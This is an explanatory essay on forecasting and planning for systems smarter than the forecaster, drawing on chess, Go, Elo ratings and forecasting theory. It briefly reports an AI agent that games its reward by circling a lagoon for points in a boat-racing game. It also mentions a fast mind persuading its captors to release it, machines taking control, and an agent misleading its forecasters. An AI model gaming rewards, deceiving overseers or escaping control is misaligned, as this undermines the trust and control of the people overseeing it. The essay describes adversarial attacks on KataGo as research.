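# Forecasting and planning for systems smarter than the forecaster

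## The problem of forecasting something smarter than yourself

Forecasting smarter systems is the problem of predicting, and planning for, outcomes that depend on agents more capable than the forecaster. Generals and chess players have always faced a mild version of it against stronger opponents. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a question of public policy, because governments and companies now have to plan around machines that outperform their own experts at some tasks and may do so at many more. Work on the problem comes from several fields that developed separately: early computing, science fiction, economics, policy analysis and the psychology of judgement.

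Chess illustrates the difficulty. A weak club player facing a grandmaster can rule out a few bad moves and guess among the rest, but she cannot reliably predict the grandmaster's next move. If she could, she could play as well as a grandmaster herself, a point known as Vinge's principle. She can still predict that the grandmaster will win, and will almost certainly be right. Under the Elo system, which rates players from their past results, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points over a long series, counting a draw as half a point.

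### What counts as smarter

"Smarter" here means better at reaching goals or answering questions in a given domain. It does not imply consciousness, and a system can be smarter than a person in one domain but not in another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far better at chess than its programmers but could do nothing else.

An agent can be better through speed, numbers or quality of thought. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of roughly human kind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would feel like nearly two years to the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that led to release.

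Vinge thought that a large computer network, together with its users, might become a superhuman mind. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects an email-list debate about his ideas, in which Damien Sullivan thought that business firms already qualified. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior analysis than one person could do.

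Quality of thought is the hardest of these to define. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to live the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He used "strong superhumanity" to describe minds that surpass ours in more than speed, and admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like.

It probably matters a good deal to the forecaster whether a system's advantage comes from speed, numbers or better thinking. If the system is only faster or more numerous, a patient person could in principle follow each step afterwards, and the surprise lies in how much gets done and how soon. If it thinks better, explanation may not help. Vernor Vinge said in an interview with the magazine *Lightspeed* that Mark Twain, brought to the present, would understand our world within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Quite a lot of the disagreement about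 advanced AI is over whether people will be in Twain's position or the goldfish's, and the answer could easily differ from one domain to another.

### Good's machine and Vinge's unwritten story

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good later explained how this could happen. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and its successors would design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good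 added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Good's short argument depends on premises he did little to defend. One is that the first ultraintelligent machine is within reach. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Another is that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection to Vinge in 1998. He argued that progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers became vastly faster over the last century without much change in the rate of progress. If thinking speed and progress are linked that loosely, faster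 thinkers alone do not guarantee an explosion. Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to make a difference. That is possible, but it leaves open how large their effect could eventually be.

Good acknowledged that he could foresee little beyond the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design its successors, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was also unsure what the first machine would be worth. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good proposed a value of a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but didn't know whether it would be positive or negative, since the machine might secure the survival of the human race or make humans redundant.

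Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, ran into the same limit in his fiction. In the 1960s he sold a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, then tried to write something like the natural sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. John Campbell, the editor who received it, began his rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces Vinge's account, in which he describes a straightforward extrapolation of technology that dropped him over an abyss. An author can describe a character who is stronger or richer than the author, but has to come up with a smarter character's thoughts in order to show them.

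At an AI conference in 1982, Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" by analogy with a black hole, from which an outsider can get only a few types of information. In a 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly by extrapolating from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He compared what would follow to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such experiments faster still would open up a similar gap, and that our models would then have to be discarded.

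That last claim is too strong, and he later stated it more modestly. By 1998 he held only that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Finney had the best reply to the stronger version. People often say that we would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand us, so Finney asked how insects manage. A butterfly knows nothing about collectors, but it flees from large animals, and some of those are people who want to catch it. Its crude model of the world is good enough for its purposes. Roaches and lice have thrived around humans with models no richer than that.

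The comparison is less reassuring than it seems. Butterflies evolved their flight response to large animals over a very long time, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman minds. Roaches are also among the species that did well around people, while many others had instincts that served them badly once people arrived. Finney is still right that useful prediction does not require understanding.

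### Structural and detailed forecasts

The butterfly example relies on a structural forecast, which predicts an outcome, direction or rate without depending on the particular steps that lead to it. A detailed forecast names particular events, methods, dates or sequences. Good's paper contains both kinds of forecast about the first ultraintelligent machine. His structural forecast was that once the machine was built, machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind, whatever the designs involved. His detailed forecast was that the machine might link its artificial neurons by tiny short-range radio sets, with the accuracy of the tuning representing the strength of each connection.

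Engineers did not take up the radio sets, and the machine did not arrive within the twentieth century, though Good thought it more probable than not that it would. Yet he also expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of how companies build AI systems in 2026. Detailed forecasts can come true, so they are not worthless, but a reader in 1965 had no good way to tell that the neural circuitry would prove a better prediction than the radio sets.

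Structural forecasts have the opposite weakness: they can be so vague that they are unlikely to be wrong. In 1998 Hanson hoped to get Vinge to make a claim that others could analyse, but he gave up in some exasperation, concluding that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. To be useful, a structural forecast has to specify a direction, size or rate that could turn out to be wrong. The forecast that a grandmaster will win meets this standard because she could lose.

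### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Thousands of past games also let us estimate the probability that the club player will lose. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a crucial distinction between uncertainty that people can measure, which he called "risk", and the kind they cannot, which he called "uncertainty". In his terms, the club player faces a risk of losing.

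Keynes made a similar distinction when he wrote about investment. Wealth exists to produce results at some distant date, and Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, thought our knowledge of such dates "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". In examples reprinted by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, he considered the weather only moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, and saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of them.

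Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses a degree of belief, so a person can always state one, even for an unprecedented event. I. J. Good, a Bayesian, defined reasoning as logic plus probability. But he listed estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred among the main difficulties in his work on how a machine might recall information. A Bayesian and a follower of Knight may agree that any probability given for the arrival of superhuman AI rests on thin evidence, but disagree about whether to give one.

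Policy analysts have a term that covers more than missing probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, spoke of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces interact
- the probabilities to put on the unknowns in that model
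- how to value the possible outcomes

Chess meets none of these conditions. The rules provide the model, ratings supply the probabilities, and both players agree that winning is good. Advanced AI plausibly meets all of them. Good's megakeynes of uncertain sign is partly an example of the third.

Philosophers sometimes define deep uncertainty more narrowly. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote a definition from an encyclopedia of operations research, in which deep uncertainty arises when people can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood, or know only that they do not know. This definition describes one person's uncertainty, while the wording of Lempert and colleagues also covers a committee whose members each have firm probabilities that conflict. AI policy often involves this kind of disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial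 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND of forecasts about AI that could do most economically valuable work, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger.

Lempert and colleagues argued that no analyst can work out the long-term future from present conditions alone, because it depends heavily on decisions by people who will live in it. In their main example, sustainable development over a century, those decision-makers are people with roughly human abilities. The difficulty is greater when some of the decisions may be made by systems smarter than the forecaster.

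### Scoring a forecast

One way to judge probability estimates is by their calibration, meaning whether events happen about as often as the estimates imply. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes a long record of questions with known answers, because a single forecast cannot show it.

A forecast can be calibrated without any insight into which outcomes are more likely. In the Arbital entry's example, Deep Blue is in a position with 20 legal moves. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can give each move a 5% chance, and because Deep Blue will play exactly one of them, the forecast is perfectly calibrated. A useful forecaster has to be calibrated and also has to move away from the even spread, towards 0% or 100%, when there is reason to.

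The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both. For a yes-or-no event it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 standing for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen". Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores as follows:

- if the event happens, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to a long run of events averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is slightly better. If the same forecaster had exaggerated and said 90% for those events, the average would have been 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

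Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions. If we treat the 20 chess moves as 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who gives each move a 5% chance gets an average score of 0.0475. This looks far better than 0.21 because 19 of the answers were bound to be "no".

Forecasting tournaments compare people by asking them all the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran a large team in a contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, and found that some volunteers stayed well ahead of the rest from year to year. Tetlock called them superforecasters, a word now used for anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. Most of the questions were about world affairs, and most closed within a year or so, which made scoring possible. The superforecasters' record therefore comes from predicting events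 in which the main actors were other people.

Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board have no track record, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's chief weaknesses. In narrower domains, smarter systems are already in use. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and a specialist can check each line of such a proof but could not have predicted it. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their own review, while they gave direction and checked the facts. They also note that leading tests of AI ability often saturate within two years of release. People who write such tests have to guess which questions will still be hard for systems that do not yet exist, and they have repeatedly underestimated those systems.

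## Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

A mathematician who can check an AI system's proof but could not have predicted it is in the same position as a club player who cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves. Vinge's principle covers both cases, though Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because an adult who knows the game already plays perfectly and can predict a supercomputer's moves, except when it chooses between equally good squares. Chess is complicated enough, and Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves unaided when they built it to play better than they did.

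Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure of their outcome.

### What a belief in skill predicts

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and co-founded an institute that studies its risks, asked what people are predicting when they call Kasparov a great chess player. His essay *Belief in Intelligence*, hosted on Read the Sequences, imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. An amateur guessing either player's next move can only choose the one that looks best to an amateur, so the guess is the same for both. If believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change the amateur's guess about any move, that belief may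 just be disguised ignorance.

Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about the final position. Someone who holds it puts most of their probability on positions in which Kasparov has won, and the more highly they rate Kasparov, the more probability they put there. There are an enormous number of such positions, and the belief doesn't specify where the pieces stand. But it still has content, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it.

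He compares this with getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger expects to reach the airport but cannot say which way the driver will turn at the next junction. Most scientific predictions work differently. Astronomers predict where a planet will be by running a model forward, and the same model gives its position on every day in between. The passenger's forecast includes no turns and does not depend on where the trip starts. It depends on the driver knowing the city, planning competently and wanting the passenger to catch the flight. Even with a good driver, a closed bridge could make the forecast wrong.

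### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People also fail to predict the moves of very bad players, so unpredictability alone is no sign of skill. Arbital separates the two cases with an imaginary program called RandomBlue.

In the earlier position with 20 legal moves, the spectator gives each move a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice. RandomBlue picks each of its moves at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position, so here it plays each move with a 5% chance. Her predictions of the next move are therefore always the same for both programs, but if she played them, she would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

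A surprising move also changes her forecast in opposite directions, depending on which program plays it. She has to know enough chess to think some moves likelier than others, because if every move has 5%, none is more surprising than another. Say she gives 60% to an obvious recapture and 1% to a move that gives away the queen, and the program gives away the queen. If it is RandomBlue, it has randomly picked a move that she had good reason to think terrible, and she expects to win sooner than before. If it is Deep Blue, she should expect to lose sooner. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates has the highest chance of winning, so it must have rated the queen sacrifice above every other move. The recapture may have been worse than she thought, but that alone would not make the sacrifice the best of 20 moves. Deep Blue has probably found an advantage in the sacrifice that she missed.

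Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose she wrote down her probabilities for the moves in every possible position. Multiplying them along each sequence of moves would give the probability of each complete game, and adding up the games that Deep Blue wins would give its chance of winning. RandomBlue uses the same probabilities, so it would have the same chance of winning. She can hold both beliefs only because nobody can do that calculation for chess.

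A chess spectator's uncertainty about Deep Blue's moves differs from a bystander's uncertainty about a combination lock. If the lock has ten switches, each up or down, a bystander who does not know the right setting gives each switch a 50% chance of being set to up, whether the person working it is a locksmith who knows the setting or a child tossing a coin. She expects the locksmith to open it and gives the child one chance in 1,024. These beliefs are consistent because the right setting is a fact about the lock that she has not seen. The chess spectator knows the rules, and the winning moves follow from them, so she lacks only the computing power to work them out. A reasoner who knows every consequence of what she knows, whom philosophers call "logically omniscient", could never be in the spectator's position. She would know what Deep Blue was going to play, and her forecast of the result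 would follow from her forecast of the moves.

### Putting a number on the gap

Chess players measure their confidence in the result with ratings. The Elo formula turns the difference *d* between two ratings into an expected score *E*, the share of the points that the higher-rated player should take:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, *d* is 0, the power of ten is 1, and *E* is 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten.

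The formula contains nothing about openings, style or particular moves. It uses ratings calculated from past results to forecast a new result, which makes it a good example of a structural forecast with a number attached. It also covers players who have never met. If Ann is rated 400 points above Bob and Bob 400 above Carl, Ann should score 99% against Carl. That inference assumes that playing strength lies on a single scale, so that anyone who beats Bob will also beat the players Bob beats.

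Very large gaps are hard to measure because the weaker side rarely scores. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several chess engines, pointed out in a forum post (*Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess*) that above a 99% score, the estimated gap depends heavily on which statistical curve one assumes. A 99% score means a gap of about 800 points on the formula above, but about 660 on the bell curve that Arpad Elo originally used. In such cases one can safely forecast that the stronger side will win, but any estimate of how much stronger it is will be unreliable.

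### Goals, mechanisms and errors

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general account of this kind of prediction, and the chess computer was one of his earliest examples. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's behavior from its physics or its program, but either method is far too laborious to be practical. Dennett's alternative, the intentional stance, is to treat the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, work out what such an agent ought to do, and predict that it will do it. Whether the machine really has beliefs and desires is disputed, but the forecast works either way.

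Dennett's player used the stance to predict the computer's moves by looking for the best move and expecting the computer to play it. Against a much stronger program, she cannot find the best move, so she can use the stance to predict only the result.

The idea of efficiency makes this more precise. An agent is efficient in a domain, relative to a forecaster, when the forecaster cannot predict its errors there. Market prices are the standard parallel. A share that trades at £100 today may well be worth £80 or £120 in a year, so today's price is probably wrong. But an ordinary investor cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. If she could, she would profit by buying or selling. The price is efficient relative to her, though perhaps not relative to the company's finance director, who knows things that she does not.

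Efficiency is a much weaker condition than perfection. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for an exact solver to judge every move. A program that learns by playing itself can win nearly all its games of this kind and still fail to follow the solver's winning line. These errors do not help a human opponent who cannot predict them.

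A forecaster who believes an opponent is efficient relative to her should distrust any plan that relies on the opponent overlooking something. For example, if she sees a way to trap a chess grandmaster, the grandmaster has probably seen it too.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

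The proof works if "accurately predict" means getting every decision right in every situation. It then shows only that a forecaster will miss some decisions, perhaps only a few. A club player cannot predict a grandmaster's whole game, but she can predict the grandmaster's reply to a check when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that Deep Blue's makers could predict that it would try to win. He also suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That is a rough guide at best, because when only one move avoids disaster, a stronger player is easier to predict than a weaker one.

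He goes further and concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof. A guarantee of safety needs limits on what a system can bring about, which can be established without predicting its actions. Nobody can foresee a strong chess engine's moves, but everyone can be certain that it will not move a rook diagonally. A comparable guarantee may well be impossible for a system that acts in the open world, but that needs a separate argument.

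Yampolskiy's own survey of the literature includes evidence that some complex systems are partly predictable. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple grid-based computer models that nobody can predict in detail without running them step by step. They found that some of these models become predictable when described coarsely, with the small-scale detail left out. An outcome forecast is coarse in the same way, because it leaves out the individual moves.

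A reader on Arbital correctly objected that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. She would then also be playing as well as Deep Blue, though far more slowly, so Vinge's principle still holds if it refers to what people can do unaided in the time available. But exact prediction may require only computing power and a copy of the program, without any insight into chess.

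In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on free will, Aaronson (2013) argued that one agent, Alice, needs only slightly more computing power than another, Bob, to predict him. For example, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science that some people find reassuring because it implies that no general method can predict what every program will do in much less time than the programs themselves take. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. For human brains, Aaronson thought the serious obstacle might be physical, because Alice may be unable to collect the necessary information about Bob.

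A company can copy its own AI system, but to predict the system's actions exactly, it would have to run the copy on everything the original will encounter. This is easy in chess, but in the open world it requires predicting the system's surroundings too. The prediction would also come from the smarter system, so its owners would be no better at working out for themselves what such a system would do. Rivals and regulators usually have no copy to run.

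Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used a similar contrarian trick in 2006 to show a limit on what simple predictors can learn. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, one can build a sequence by asking the predictor for its guess at each step and writing the other digit. The predictor is wrong every time. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and this sequence can be produced by the predictor plus a few extra instructions. Every predictor therefore fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself, so a program that can learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity must be at least about that complex itself.

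Legg's result doesn't justify despair about forecasting smarter minds, though it is sometimes read that way, because his sequence is constructed only to defeat one predictor. A grandmaster could also prove the spectators wrong by losing on purpose, but she wants to win, so their forecast of the result still holds. An agent that aimed to mislead its forecasters would be much closer to Legg's case.

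There is also a positive theoretical result. "Logical Induction" (Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, 2016) describes good reasoning for someone who, like the spectator watching Deep Blue, cannot compute every consequence of her beliefs. The theory uses an imaginary market in which traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, including statements about what a given program will output. A share pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the reasoner's probability for that statement. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum.

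Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner can learn to assign good probabilities to the results of computations long before it could finish running them. For a digit of pi too far out to calculate, it settles on 10% for each possible value, provided that no fast method finds a pattern. If every program in a family gives the same answer and a fast method can list the family, the reasoner's confidence in that answer approaches certainty without running each program to the end.

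So it can be reasonable to hold firm probabilities about a process that one cannot follow. The theory gives much less support for doing so in practice, because its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The algorithm also learns from many similar questions whose answers eventually come in. Chess provides plenty of these, but a forecaster facing a new kind of system may have none.

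### Knowing the goal

In practice, the method works only when the forecaster knows the agent's goal, the gap in ability is large enough to decide the outcome, and the setting matches the one in which the agent built its track record.

The rules of chess define the goal, but the trainers of an AI system know what they rewarded, which is not always what they wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race. A forecaster who expected a highly skilled player to win the race would have been right about the program's skill but wrong about the result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces both successes and failures of this kind to training that rewards whatever brings high returns,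 with or without human precedent. Such training produces strategies that no expert had considered, and it also produces solutions that earn the reward without doing what the trainers intended.

Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from its past. If one short description covers the results of the agent's earlier actions, its future actions will probably have similar results. This is sensible, but several descriptions can fit the same history. If an agent has only raced on tracks where winning and collecting points go together, its history fits both "it wins races" and "it collects points", which can predict different results on other tracks.

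### AlphaGo's out-of-date record

Outcome forecasting had a public test in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Both sides were playing to win. The forecasters' evidence was AlphaGo's October 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, in which it won all five official games. Toby Manning, who refereed that match, told Scientific American that he had expected Fan to win and that Go players had thought a program of professional strength was about ten years away.

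The professionals then studied the games and mostly concluded that Lee Sedol would win, but AlphaGo beat him 4–1. *Part 4 AI versus human expectations* (2016), a blog post that collected their predictions, quotes the former champion Lee Changho predicting a win for Lee Sedol. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, a page by a maker of Go software, gave the usual reasons, which were that Fan had made mistakes Lee was unlikely to make, that AlphaGo had made some too, and that Fan had beaten it in two unofficial games. Two weeks before the match, the Associated Press reporter Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that Lee Sedol was sure he would win but less sure about a rematch a year later.

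The experts probably read the Fan games accurately. But a record against a weaker opponent shows a player's minimum strength and gives little evidence of how much stronger the player might be, especially when the player, like AlphaGo, tries to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. DeepMind also kept training AlphaGo for five months after those games. Lee Sedol evidently expected it to improve but underestimated how fast.

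The second game contained a real-life version of the RandomBlue puzzle. AlphaGo's creative moves surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), and one of those moves, Move 37, went against centuries of accepted practice. Such moves gave viewers reason to raise their estimate of AlphaGo's chances if they already thought it the stronger player, and to lower it if they thought it a gifted imitator. AlphaGo won that game, but in the fourth, its only loss, it answered an unexpected move by Lee with several strange moves that were mistakes. An odd move is evidence of hidden strength only to the extent that the forecaster already has grounds to think the player efficient.

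### Giving odds

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, so the results show how large a gap in skill has to be to make up for the missing material. A knight used to be more than enough to offset an engine's advantage over a strong human. In 2008 the engine Rybka, among the strongest of its day, gave a knight to John Meyer, a player well below grandmaster level, and lost all four games. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, by a developer who posts as Marcogio9 (2024), gives the best official result at knight odds up to then as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by the engine Komodo Dragon in three matches with grandmasters.

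Then the developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero trained special networks for odds play, and the results changed quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game against the engine's knight-odds version, drew seven and lost six. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a blitz match at knight odds and then played a version that gave up a rook. He lost again, which surprised him, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, because he had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference.

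The table adds two sets of rook-odds results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and the one winning score in a blitz challenge that Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes. In that challenge, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time for the game | Leela's share of the points |
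|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 88% of 16 games |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% of 14 games |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% of 34 games |

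By the Elo formula, a 71% score corresponds to a gap of about 155 points, so in Jerusalem Leela, playing without a rook, performed like a player rated about 2321. Against top grandmasters at blitz, it performed at about 2909. Most of that roughly 600-point difference comes from the time limits. With a few minutes for the whole game, the best players in the world could not keep the advantage of an extra rook. Kaufman estimates that with hours to think, an international master rated about 2400, well short of the world's best, could break even.

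Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated until the human makes an error. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as judged by a stronger engine. But this works only against an opponent who errs. Kaufman noted in his earlier post that the Elo value of a knight may be infinite against a strong enough player, because even perfect play could not save the side without it. To predict that the smarter side will win, a forecaster therefore needs some idea of what each side starts with and how long its opponent has to think.

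Go players underestimated Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. Before the match, KataGo had never lost to a professional in many unofficial games at that handicap, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*. Many experts thought that a single win for Shin would be a success, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones.

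Shin Jin-seo had studied KataGo for months, and in the second game he followed a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications (Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). The unofficial games had not prepared anyone for an opponent like that. Still, three games is a small sample. A player with a one-in-three chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 26% of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and before the match he had called an even game impossible to win (International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

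### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even KataGo can lose to a program trained solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such a program, called an adversary, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

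The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, so that the game ended while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This was arguably a technicality, and it worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. After the researchers blocked it, a second adversary found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the adversary still won 72%.

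Most amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional in ordinary even games. No set of Elo ratings can represent these results. The adversary's 96% score against one version of KataGo would put it about 540 points above the program, and therefore far above the amateurs who beat the adversary. Strength does not fall on a single scale here, so we cannot infer from KataGo's record how it will do against its next opponent.

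Vinge's principle holds up better. The adversary had a copy of KataGo's network to consult, so it could have played strong Go by copying KataGo's moves. It used the copy only to anticipate KataGo's replies. People did not need the copy once they had seen the adversary's trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the study, learned to use the trick to beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help during the game.

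KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that and other defences worked. The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But new versions of the ring attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games and the May 2024 network in 56%, even though the latter examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. A newly trained attacker, with less than 5% as much training as the final defender, then won 81% of games against it, with the defender at a lower search setting. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the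 positions it misjudges.

Novices can quickly learn to handle the ring, so KataGo was never efficient relative to people in those positions, but nobody knew this for years. The intentional stance did not help anyone discover it. Another attack that Tseng and colleagues found induces KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, which nobody would expect from reasoning about its goal. To predict errors like these, forecasters have to look at how the program learned, or test it against opponents that its training left out.

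## What can be ruled out about a smarter system

Go players overrated KataGo for years because nobody had found the ring trick. Planners usually worry more about underrating a system. To avoid that, they need an upper limit on abilities they cannot model, and such limits are easiest to find in small games.

A computer can check all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, which proves that either player can force a draw. A child who has learned the correct replies will therefore never lose, however clever the opponent. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta finished a computation, begun 18 years earlier, proving that perfect play by both sides in draughts also ends in a draw. No future system can force a win from the opening position against someone who can consult their solution, though a person playing from memory would lose to a good program.

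### Rich domains

These proofs cover only the game as written. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win an actual game of chess that appear in no rulebook, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, or switching the pieces while he looks away. A rich domain is too large to search, and nobody knows its rules well enough to say what is impossible in it. An actual chess game between people is rich, but chess as written is not, because its rules are complete even though it is too large to search.

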